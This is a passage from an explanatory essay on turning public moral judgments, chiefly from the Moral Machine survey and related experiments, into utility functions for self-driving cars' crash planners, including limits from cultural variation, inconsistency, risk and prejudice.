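The sizes of the AMCEs depend on which dilemmas the survey included, which makes them a poor choice of weights for a planner. Suppose half of the age dilemmas had set two young groups or two old groups against each other. People would have spared each group half of the time, so the overall share of young groups spared would have fallen to (74.5% + 50%)/2, or about 62%, and the AMCE for age to about 0.25, even though nobody's opinion of children had changed. Awad and colleagues point out that adding such dilemmas in equal numbers would halve the effects for five of the features and leave the effect for number of lives unchanged.

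The completely random dilemmas show the same dependence. When one side has a single character, replacing an adult with a girl raises the chance that people spare that side by only 0.15. The other side can have up to five characters, so the number of lives often determines whom people spare, regardless of the single character's age.

An AMCE also averages over all the other features, whereas a planner faces one particular combination of them. People generally favour the young and those crossing legally, but these averages don't determine what the planner should do about a child who runs across on a red light.

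### Who answered

The visitors chose to take part, and they don't resemble the general population. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education. Only the preference for pedestrians changed much. This is somewhat reassuring, but the method assumes that, for example, the older women who visited the site think like other older women.

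Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. The team examined six of their characteristics, including religious and political views, and none reversed any of the nine preferences. Men, for example, also favoured sparing women, though less strongly than women did.

Preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their AMCEs were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also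 had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women. The preference for people crossing legally was about equally strong in all three clusters, although within them people from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of those who crossed illegally.

A single set of weights would therefore misrepresent people's preferences in large parts of the world. But the clusters differ mostly in how strong their preferences are, and much less in which option they favor.

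### From choices to a utility function

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used the survey's answers to estimate a utility function that scores any combination of characters. It has the form

u(x) = w · F(x)

Here x lists the characters an option would spare, F(x) counts their features, and w contains a weight for each feature. The dot means multiplying each count by its weight and adding up the results. For instance, sparing a female doctor adds the weights for "female" and "doctor" to the total.

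People who face the same dilemma don't all choose the same option, so the model also needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. Kim and colleagues used the logistic rule:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_swerve − u_stay))

If the two options have equal utility, the probability of choosing to swerve is 50%. It rises to 73% when the utility of swerving is higher by 1, and to about 90% when it is higher by 2.2.

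Suppose the car will kill two elderly people on a green light if it stays in its lane, and a girl on a red light if it swerves. With invented weights, the calculation is:

| Feature | Weight | Count if the car swerves | Count if the car stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person spared | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Elderly | −0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Child | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Crossing on red | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Utility** | | **1.2** | **1.3** |

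Swerving has a utility 0.1 lower than staying, so the model predicts that 47.5% of people will choose it. If the girl had a green light too, staying would be worth 1.8 and the share would fall to about 35%. If she were on red and there were three elderly people instead of two, swerving would be worth 1.8 and the share would rise to about 62%. Unlike a list of AMCEs, the function predicts a share for each combination of these factors.

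To estimate the weights, a computer looks for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. This doesn't work for one person without further information, because a session has 13 answers and the model has 18 features, so there are more unknown weights than answers. Someone who spared the elderly in both of their age dilemmas might have a strong preference for the elderly, or might have been thinking about the traffic lights.

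Kim and colleagues dealt with this by making the model hierarchical. They assumed that each person's weights vary around the average for a group, such as a country, and estimated the group's average and spread together with the individual weights. The model then treats someone with few answers as fairly typical of the group until their choices suggest otherwise. It also estimates which weights are correlated. If people who value babies highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer about one helps to estimate the weight for the other. Kim and colleagues illustrated the method with 1,287 answers from 99 Danes, which gave a Danish average and clearly different weights for individual Danes.

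The researchers tested the model by estimating weights from each person's first eight answers and predicting the other five. Its accuracy improved as they added more people to the group. A version that estimated each person's weights separately didn't improve, since it couldn't use other people's answers.

The fitted utilities also tracked response times, which weren't used to fit the model. Among 1,727 American respondents, answers took longer when the predicted probability of swerving was close to 50%. This suggests that the difference in utility corresponds to how hard people find a choice, but it is less clear that it also corresponds to how much is morally at stake.

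### Is a sum enough?

The formula and the example assume that the value of sparing a group is the sum of separate contributions. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) tested that assumption on 15,226,477 answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

Their simplest model of this kind gives each of the twenty characters a fixed value and adds up the values in each group. Another leaves out the characters and uses only two penalties, one for a group that the car must swerve to save and one for a group that is crossing illegally. A hybrid model combines the values with the penalties. All three use the logistic rule. The researchers compared them with a neural network that received the same information but could combine it in any way, using more than 3,000 adjustable numbers against the hybrid's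 22. They tested each model on dilemmas that they hadn't used to fit it.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Character values and penalties | 75.6% |
| The same, plus six comparisons between groups | 76.0% |
| Final model, with combinations of features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

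The last row is an upper limit on any model's score. People disagree about the same dilemma, so even a model that always predicted the most common answer would be wrong about everyone in the minority. The true limit is probably lower, because the calculation used the same answers it was predicting, and a dilemma that only one person answered counts as a perfect prediction. Since guessing would score 50%, a simple sum with two penalties covers at least 84% of the distance between guessing and the best possible score, which is impressive for a model with 22 numbers.

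The remaining errors weren't random, however. Agrawal and colleagues looked for them by comparing the hybrid model with the neural network instead of with the raw answers, because the largest gaps between a model and the answers are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did. The network, which was trained on all of these dilemmas, predicted 16.8%.

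The hybrid model's worst errors came in dilemmas where the car would hit a human crossing illegally if it stayed on course, and an animal crossing legally if it swerved. In one of these, the model predicted that 69.9% of people would choose to hit the human. Only 30.1% did, and the network predicted 27.2%. The model's penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together exceeded the difference in value between a human and an animal. Most people seem to follow something like a rule that humans come before animals, regardless of who is crossing legally.

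The researchers added a term for dilemmas between humans and animals, and others for contrasts such as young against old and more against fewer. They then repeated the comparison and added terms for combinations of features. The final model predicted as many answers correctly as the network did. On a stricter measure, which reflects how well a model ranks dilemmas by the likelihood of a given choice, the score rose from 0.814 for the hybrid to 0.830, compared with 0.833 for the network. The added terms closed most of the gap while keeping the model a formula that a person could read.

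### Fault doesn't simply add up

Some later findings bear on the earlier problem of how a score should treat fault. Suppose people must choose between saving a girl and saving an elderly woman, and then a younger woman is added to each group. A model that adds up the characters' values predicts the same choice, because the two additions cancel out. Agrawal and colleagues found that people mostly chose this way when the girl was crossing legally or there was no signal. But when the girl's group was crossing illegally, people were less willing to spare it once it included an adult.

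The likely explanation is that people excuse a child for ignoring a red light but don't excuse the adult beside her. How much an illegal crossing matters depends on who is doing it, so it can't have a fixed weight of its own. Counting one penalty per person on a red light, as in the worked example, doesn't solve this. It would also predict a change when the elderly woman's group breaks the rule, but people's answers stayed much the same in that case. A single penalty for any group that includes an adult crossing illegally would fit people's answers better.

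A follow-up experiment with about 2,000 paid participants mostly supported the finding. Three of the four differences that the researchers had predicted appeared, as did seven of the eight cases where they had predicted no difference. The experiment also confirmed two less attractive patterns. When the choice was between a human and a dog, people spared criminals less often than other humans. When no signal showed who was crossing legally, they treated a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if that person were crossing illegally, but gave a woman or an athlete the benefit of the doubt.

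This counts only against the simplest kind of utility function, in which each character and each broken rule has its own number and the planner adds them up. A more complex function can contain a term for a child on a red light, just as it can let recklessness reduce the weight of a death. An accuracy of 75.6% can also mislead readers about how well the simplest kind would work in a car. A few badly predicted dilemmas barely affect an average over 15 million answers, but a car that faced one of them would do the opposite of what most people wanted.

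### When the score depends on the alternative

The term for humans against animals causes a different problem because it depends on both groups. A pedestrian gets the bonus when the other group consists of animals but not when it contains people, so the score of an option depends on what else the car could do.

Suppose a man crossing on red is worth 0.5, each dog adds 0.3, and humans get a bonus of 2 whenever one group is all human and the other all animal (invented numbers again). The model then makes these comparisons:

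- Sparing the man is better than sparing four dogs, by 2.5 to 1.2.
- Sparing four dogs is better than sparing the man and a dog together, by 1.2 to 0.8, since the mixed group gets no bonus.
- Sparing the man and a dog is better than sparing the man alone, by 0.8 to 0.5.

These comparisons form a cycle, so no utility function fits all three. The survey could never reveal such a cycle directly, because every dilemma has only two options. But a planner usually compares many paths, so a formula can predict choices between pairs very well and still be unusable as a planner's score. Agrawal and colleagues wanted to explain human judgments, not drive a car, so this is not a criticism of their work.

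A designer could remove the cycle by dropping the bonus and giving every human a much larger value. The formula would then predict that almost everyone saves two people rather than one, but 15% to 20% of choices in the survey went against the larger group. Although it would predict the public's choices poorly, the formula might still work for a car's planner, which only has to identify the better option.

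### Why a fitted weight is not a moral value

Suppose people spare a child rather than an elderly person 90% of the time. The odds are nine to one, and it is easy to conclude that they consider the child's life nine times as valuable. The logistic rule implies nothing of the kind. It converts the probability into a difference between two utilities:

u(child) − u(elderly person) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

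Utilities of 3.2 for a child and 1 for an elderly person differ by 2.2, and so do utilities of 12.2 and 10. Both pairs therefore predict the same answers when people choose between saving one child and saving one elderly person. But under the first pair a child is worth 3.2 elderly people, and under the second about 1.2.

Dilemmas with groups of different sizes can distinguish between the two pairs of numbers. If the choice is between one child and two elderly people, the first pair predicts that 77% of people will spare the child, and the second predicts that practically everyone will spare the two elderly people. The survey includes such dilemmas, so researchers can estimate how many elderly people it takes to balance one child in the public's view. That number is a much better candidate for a moral weight than the probability of 90%.

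But it's still not the number a planner needs, because real crashes involve risk. Suppose one path has a 50% chance of killing the child and the other is certain to kill the elderly person. With utilities of 3.2 for the child and 1 for the elderly person, the expected losses are 1.6 and 1, so the car kills the elderly person. With 12.2 and 10, they are 6.1 and 10, so the car takes the path that might kill the child. Using people's choices between different numbers of deaths to pick one pair of utilities helps only if people think a 50% chance of a death is half as bad as a certain death. The Moral Machine can't test that, because every character's fate is certain. Awad and colleagues call this certainty technologically unrealistic but say they needed to assume it to keep the project tractable.

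A high probability may also reflect wide agreement about a small difference. Nearly everyone would take €11 over €10, but €11 is worth only 10% more. Similarly, if age were the only difference they could see, nearly everyone might spare a 30-year-old over a 31-year-old without thinking the year mattered much.

Disagreement and carelessness, on the other hand, make weights look smaller. A figure of 90% could mean that everyone is slightly torn, or that nine people in ten would always spare the child and the tenth never would. In the second case, the difference of 2.2 describes nobody's view. A hierarchical model can partly separate the two cases by estimating each person's weights, but somebody must then merge those weights into one set. A voting system built on the same data is one attempt to do this. If a fifth of visitors clicked at random, a true figure of 90% would appear as 82%, and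 the fitted difference would drop from 2.2 to 1.5. Carelessness may have weakened the results in this way, because the effects were larger among people who opened the written description of a dilemma than among those who only looked at the pictures.

Even a perfect measurement of people's preferences wouldn't settle whether a car should follow them. People in the survey tended to spare executives over homeless people, but that isn't a reason to build a car that does the same. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers needn't follow the public here, and the German ethics code forbids it. A designer could set the weights on status, fitness and gender to zero and keep the rest, but choosing which weights to delete takes a moral judgment that the survey can't supply. If designers make that judgment for some weights, it's fair to ask why they should trust the survey about the others.

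### Language models on the same dilemmas

Researchers have also put these dilemmas to language models, partly because the car industry is exploring their use in driving. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model versions, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, and measured how far each one's nine AMCEs were from the human ones. The distance shrank slowly as models grew, by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially small ones. However, Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models and found that updates sometimes moved a model further from human answers. The answers can also depend on the persona a model is told to adopt. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to answer as a progressive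 person, and its preference for people of high status reversed, although human progressives and conservatives answer these dilemmas in much the same way. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge people by two of their past acts. The sum of the separate ratings explained 73% of the variation, but extreme good deeds counted for more than they would in a simple sum.

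Distance from the human AMCEs is a questionable measure of moral agreement. Several versions of GPT-4 had AMCEs above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and for saving more lives, where the human figures are around 0.6. Ahmad and Takemoto see this as an excessive emphasis on certain principles, but it could equally be consistency. A model that always spared the younger group, the choice most people make, would have an AMCE of 1 for age, against 0.49 for humans. It would agree with the majority every time but appear far from human opinion, because the human figure also reflects how much people disagree with one another.

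## Whether measured preferences are stable and endorsed

A visitor to the Moral Machine who thought a car should ignore gender couldn't say so, and whatever they clicked still counted towards the weight for women or for men. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters by offering people a third answer, to treat both groups equally.

### A third answer

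Bigman and Gray recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. Each person answered eight questions about how to program a car, covering features such as age, gender, status and the number of lives. About half of them, assigned at random, had to choose which group the car should kill to save the other. The rest could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

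When people had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% also wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every question except the number of lives.

The two versions would give a planner very different weights. Under the logistic rule, a share of 87.7% for women implies a utility difference of ln(0.877 / 0.123), or about 2, between a woman and a man. Answers from people offered the third option put the difference close to zero. The large majority for women probably reflects only a slight leaning, because about 55% of choices in the Moral Machine favoured women when other features also varied.

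In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded the third answer to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only the structure of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

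In a reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the main study. Its first two answers mention killing, but the third, equal treatment, doesn't, which makes it more attractive on a quick reading. Awad and colleagues suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe equal treatment just as accurately. The wording probably had some effect, since support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions when the third answer mentioned killing. But the majorities for equal treatment on gender, fitness and status are too large for wording alone to explain.

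The reply also contained new data. After the 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine visitors could open a page with nine sliders and set how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Each slider started at the site's estimate based on that person's choices, and 585,531 people, over 99% of those who saw the page, moved at least one. The starting positions may have pulled people towards their earlier answers, but the pattern was similar among those who had moved the slider in question.

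| Feature | Choices in the dilemmas | Most common view on the sliders | With a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 80–85% for more lives | Save more | Equality not the most common answer |
| Age | 74.5% for the young | Save the young | About 80% for equality |
| Legality | 65–70% for legal crossing | Save the law-abiding | 53.1% for the law-abiding (second study) |
| Social status | 65% for high status | Equality | 84.7% for equality (second study) |
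| Fitness | 60% for the fit | Equality | 88.8% for equality (second study) |
| Gender | 55% for women | Equality | 97.9% for equality |

Awad and colleagues found that people's choices in the dilemmas differed clearly from their slider answers only on social status. They favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas, but when asked directly, they wanted the car to treat both groups alike. Their choices in the dilemmas had already shown only weak preferences based on gender and fitness.

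The real disagreement is about age, where the slider responses agree with the dilemma responses but the third answer contradicts them. Awad and colleagues allow that the two methods may measure different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" that haven't settled yet. If so, the public may have no definite preference about how much a car should favour children.

None of this is an argument against using a utility function, since a weight of zero on gender is as easy to program as any other. With that weight, the car would need another way to choose between a man and a woman who were otherwise alike, such as staying in its lane or picking at random, and "treat them equally" doesn't specify which.

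### Approving of a car and buying it

People can also endorse a rule without wanting to be subject to it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about cars that could save pedestrians by sacrificing their own passengers. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

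In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car, on a scale from 1 to 100, was 50 if it protected its passengers at all costs and 19 if it would sacrifice the respondent and their relative. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 without a law requiring cars to minimise casualties and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want other people's cars to minimise casualties but their own to protect them.

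A function meant to represent the all-things-considered ranking should record people's moral judgments, not their buying preferences. Buying preferences reflect what people want for themselves, and a person who would rather not pay a tax can still think it fair. A parent may refuse to buy such a car out of duty to their child, which is a moral consideration too, but the surveys let people express that duty in their moral ratings. Imagining a relative in the car lowered those ratings without reversing them, and the lower ratings are a better guide to the weight of family duties than a refusal to buy.

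Buying intentions still matter in deciding whether a car should act on the function. Suppose that self-protecting AVs would save 1,000 lives a year compared with human drivers, and that casualty-minimising AVs would save 1,010 if equally popular. If the possibility of being sacrificed put off a third of buyers, the casualty-minimising AVs would save only about 673. A regulator could then agree that the casualty-minimising function ranks crashes correctly and still allow self-protecting cars. Bonnefon and colleagues raise this possibility, but add that attitudes from early in a public debate may not last.

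### Driving instead of clicking

A person's survey answer may not match what they would do at the wheel. To get closer to real driving, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) used a headset to put 105 people in the driver's seat of a simulated car in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*. Two obstacles appeared out of fog, one in each lane, and the driver had to choose which to hit. The obstacles came from a set of 17 that included objects, animals, people and groups.

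The team then compared three models of the choices. The first gave each of the 153 pairs its own number, which allows for cyclic preferences. The second gave each obstacle a single value, as a simple utility function would, and the third gave one value to each of five categories, such as animals or single humans. When participants had four seconds to decide, the single-value model predicted 91.6% of choices, the category model 91.2% and the pair model 89.3%.

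That strongly supports a single scale, but the task was easier than the Moral Machine's because many pairs set a person against an animal or an object. The model of pairs contained a cycle, in which a goat was worth more than a boar, the boar more than a deer, and the deer more than the goat. But with 909 choices across 153 pairs, each pair appeared only about six times, so the cycle could easily have arisen by chance.

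When drivers had only one second, the accuracy of the single values fell to 80.8%. Drivers also made obvious mistakes more often. When one lane was empty, they hit the only obstacle 12.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% when they had four seconds. Sütfeld and colleagues see this as an argument for letting software decide. These mistakes are also a reason not to train that software on what drivers do in real emergencies.

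Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, tested 189 people in a similar simulator. When drivers had to hit either one adult or two, only seven (about 4%) hit the two. This is far below the 15% to 20% of Moral Machine choices that went against the larger group, probably because the simulator's two options differed only in the number of people. Most drivers would also steer onto a pavement and hit one person there to spare a larger group on the road.

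In another scene, drivers could save a group only by driving off a cliff. About half were willing to do so even for the smallest groups, and the best single threshold for the whole sample lay between four and five people saved. Drivers seemed more willing to sacrifice themselves here than people's reluctance to buy a self-sacrificing car would suggest, but nobody in a simulator is in danger. Some participants also said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone, so they may have thought they were choosing between injuring others and dying themselves.

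In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) tested whether the headset itself changes people's answers. They gave 85 people the same kinds of choices as realistic scenes and as text. Half the participants used a headset and half a desktop screen. In a second experiment, 93 people made the choices under different time limits. Across the conditions, participants spared children about 90% of the time, elderly people about 10% and women about 60%. The method made little difference, although in the second experiment people valued the elderly more highly in realistic scenes than in text.

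The method matters much more when the question is whether to kill someone as a means. In *Virtual Morality*, an experiment on the footbridge dilemma, 10% of people who read the story said they would push the man to save five others, while 63.3% of those who faced the scene in virtual reality did push him. A designer would therefore set a much larger penalty for killing as a means using the written answers than using the virtual reality results. Neither figure is obviously the right one, since readers have time to think and people in virtual reality have a clearer view of the five about to die.

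### Sharing out small risks

In all of these choices, the outcome, or at least the collision, is certain. Several studies have added risk. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which people were asked to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected how many did.

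*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) compared situations of risk, where people know the probabilities, with situations of uncertainty, where they don't. Its two studies, with 1,638 participants, found a preference for default behaviour, such as staying in the lane. In the Moral Machine, whose dilemmas have certain outcomes, this preference was among the weakest. A weight for staying in the lane based on those dilemmas may therefore be too small when the outcome of swerving is uncertain.

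Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied a non-emergency situation. They showed a representative sample of 1,807 Germans an AV driving between two other vehicles and let each person move it left or right in 99 steps. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and it became more likely as the AV got closer to another vehicle. The middle position minimised the chance of any collision.

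This example uses invented numbers to show what different planners would do. The car on the left has five people in it and the car on the right has one. In the middle, the AV has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each car. Each move of ten steps to the right halves the chance of hitting the left car and doubles the chance of hitting the right one.

| AV's position | Chance of a collision, per million | Expected deaths per million, AV empty | Expected deaths per million, one passenger in the AV |
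|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 steps right | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 20 steps right | 4.25 | 5.25 | 9.5 |

A planner that avoids collisions stays in the middle, and so does one that protects only its passenger. A planner that minimises expected deaths moves to the right. It moves less far when it has a passenger, because the passenger would die in either collision, which makes the two collisions more alike.

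Participants moved the AV away from the car with more passengers, both when they imagined the AV empty and when they imagined themselves inside it. Each one-unit increase in the ratio of passengers shifted an empty AV by about 2.2 steps and an occupied one by about 1.6. Minimising deaths would predict a difference in this direction, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a follow-up with about 100 of the same people, 92% correctly said that the middle was safest for the AV, so most participants probably knew that they were accepting some extra risk by moving away from it.

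Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be milder when risks are small. They may be right, but their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they asked where the AV should drive. Bonnefon and colleagues also found that people approved of sacrifice when asked what was moral, and the conflict appeared when people were asked about buying an AV.

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the work to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries. Most again balanced the probability of a crash against its severity. Their answers were strikingly similar across countries, whereas the Moral Machine had found clear cultural differences. In the German study, people seemed to give cyclists slightly more room than motorists, but the larger study found no significant difference.

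### Allais and Ellsberg

These results suggest that people can make sensible trade-offs under risk, but not that their choices maximise expected utility. Roff doubts that human intuitions can supply reliable data for a car. She cites two patterns of choice, one that Maurice Allais described in 1953 and another that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

Allais's puzzle about millions of francs also works with injuries. Suppose one manoeuvre is certain to break a pedestrian's leg. Another has a 10% chance of leaving the pedestrian unhurt, an 89% chance of breaking their leg and a 1% chance of killing them. Someone might well prefer the certain broken leg. Now suppose the pedestrian is in much greater danger. One manoeuvre has an 11% chance of a broken leg and an 89% chance of death, and the other has a 10% chance of no injury and a 90% chance of death. The same person might prefer the second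 manoeuvre, since death is almost as likely either way and being unhurt is much better than a broken leg.

No utility for the broken leg fits both answers. If death is 0, being unhurt is 1 and a broken leg is L, then:

- preferring the certain broken leg requires L > 0.10 + 0.89L, so L must be above 0.909
- preferring the 10% chance of no injury requires 0.10 > 0.11L, so L must be below 0.909

The second choice differs from the first only in that an 89% chance of a broken leg, common to both manoeuvres, is replaced by an 89% chance of death. By the independence axiom, that change shouldn't affect which manoeuvre someone prefers.

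Ellsberg's pattern concerns unknown probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. For the same prize, most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a black one, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. They seem to be avoiding bets with unknown odds.

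An AV often faces unknown odds. It may have good data on how adults behave at a crossing but very little on a child chasing a dog. A planner that maximises expected utility has to assign a probability to the child's next move and treat it like any other probability. People who prefer known odds, as in Ellsberg's pattern, would want the car to keep further from the child than that probability alone justifies, so a designer would have to add a separate penalty for not knowing the odds.

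Roff concludes that we must decide whether we want to model moral dilemmas or solve them. If the aim is to model people, an expected utility function does not fit anyone who chooses as Allais and Ellsberg describe. If the aim is to solve the dilemmas, a designer can treat some of the answers as mistakes, but then has to choose which of two conflicting answers to discard, such as the one about the certain broken leg or the one about the likely death. The pattern of choices doesn't determine which one is the mistake.

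### A test of consistency

Moral choices fit a utility function better when the outcomes are certain. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war it was bound to win. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save a larger number of soldiers. In most of the 21 scenarios, people could also choose a compromise that killed some civilians to save some soldiers. The scenarios differed in how many soldiers were at risk and how many each civilian death would save.

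The test looks for contradictions between choices. Suppose someone spares 2 million civilians and 2 million soldiers when they could have spared 1 million civilians and 5 million soldiers. In another scenario, they spare 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers when they could have spared 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers. Each option they rejected would have spared 1 million more soldiers, and just as many civilians, as the option they chose in the other scenario. No function that gives higher scores for sparing more lives can fit both choices. Economists call the rule against such contradictions, including those that involve longer chains of choices, the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

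Someone could break the rule up to 152 times over the 21 scenarios, and the median simulated person answering at random broke it 61 times. When both the soldiers and the civilians were unwilling participants in the war, 71% of real people never broke it. Some of them passed easily because they always chose the same extreme, but 59% of the people who made compromises also never broke it.

Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a function to the average answers. With its parameters rounded, it is approximately

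v = √(0.61c) + √(0.39s)

where c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, in millions. If the country can spare 4 million civilians and no soldiers, 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers, or no civilians and 6 million soldiers, the scores are about 1.56, 2.19 and 1.53, so the compromise wins. A sum with fixed weights would always favour one of the extremes, or rank all the options equally. Because of the square roots, each further life saved in a group adds less than the one before. This is a utility function, but not one that a planner could build by giving every person a constant value.

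The weights also changed with the story. The weight on civilians was 0.61 when nobody was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians supported the war. People took responsibility into account and still chose consistently within each story, as a utility function with a term for fault would require.

Psychologists disagree about how people make moral compromises, though for a car's designer the consistency of those compromises matters more than its cause. In Joshua Greene's theory, emotional rules against harm compete with deliberate reasoning about consequences. Greene says his theory allows for compromises, but *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) argues that it can't explain why they are so consistent.

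### Different answers on different days

Guzmán and colleagues tested whether a person's answers to different scenarios were consistent with each other, but not whether the person would give the same answers a week later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session in a different layout.

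In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, answers to easy pairs were over 99% stable. On three controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time, and only five people answered every repeated pair consistently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, their answers changed 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

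Some of this instability is compatible with a fixed utility function. Under the logistic rule, someone whose utilities for two options differ by 1.8 would pick the better one about 86% of the time, even if their preferences never changed. Consistent with this, Boerstler and colleagues found that people wavered most when they gave the two options similar scores. Participants also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, so haste is an unlikely explanation.

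But some people may really have changed how they decide. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, not much more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Agreement was 88.6% for simulated answers that followed a fixed rule perfectly. People with steady values would also score below 88.6% if they sometimes clicked on the wrong patient, because the simulated answers contained no such slips.

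Keswani and colleagues found signs of both explanations. Some people considered fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. A designer should probably average out random variation, but if someone changes their mind after reflection, that is a reason to use the later answer. If they drop a feature because they are tired, the earlier answer is better. These three causes could look the same in a record of clicks, so researchers would have to ask people why their answers changed.

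A survey as large as the Moral Machine can average out a lot of random variation, but not a shift that affects most people in the same direction, such as a tendency to simplify after many dilemmas. These studies were also about kidneys, so the rates might differ for crashes. But Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work on trolley-style dilemmas in which between 8% and 20% of people reversed their answer.

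Near-ties matter, even though someone who wavers between two options presumably thinks neither is much worse. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients aren't indifferent to who gets the kidney, and two pedestrians aren't indifferent to which of them is hit. If the public's answers don't clearly favor either one, a designer has no good reason to let a tiny difference in fitted weights decide.

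### Stable prejudices

A preference can pass all of these tests and still be a prejudice. Someone who always sacrifices the homeless person never contradicts themselves and gives the same answer every week. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might well show a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people wanted self-driving cars to act on it.

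Asking people what they endorse removes some of these preferences, as the sliders did for social status, but it works only for prejudices that people are ashamed of. In a society that openly valued one group's lives less, people would set the sliders to match that bias. People may also give the answer they know sounds better, even if they don't believe it, a risk that Awad and colleagues raise about Bigman and Gray's method.

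The reasons people give for their choices are harder to fake than clicks, and some reasons are better than others. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate AVs. They presented two crash dilemmas and then changed the details to find out which principles led the experts to change or keep their opinions. For example, if someone would spare a child because the child has more years to live, we can ask whether they would also spare a healthy adult over a sick one. If people keep a preference after such questions, there is a better case for including it in the utility function, although people can also find clever ways to defend a prejudice.

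Awad and colleagues defend their survey as a way for policymakers to learn what citizens prefer and anticipate which crashes will offend the public, not as a source of weights to copy into a car. This seems right, and it means the data are useful even where the law forbids acting on them. For example, the responses suggest that if a regulator bans cars from considering age, many people will be outraged the first time a car spares an elderly man and hits a child. The regulator can keep the ban and explain the reasons for it beforehand.

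## Combining many people's views into one ranking

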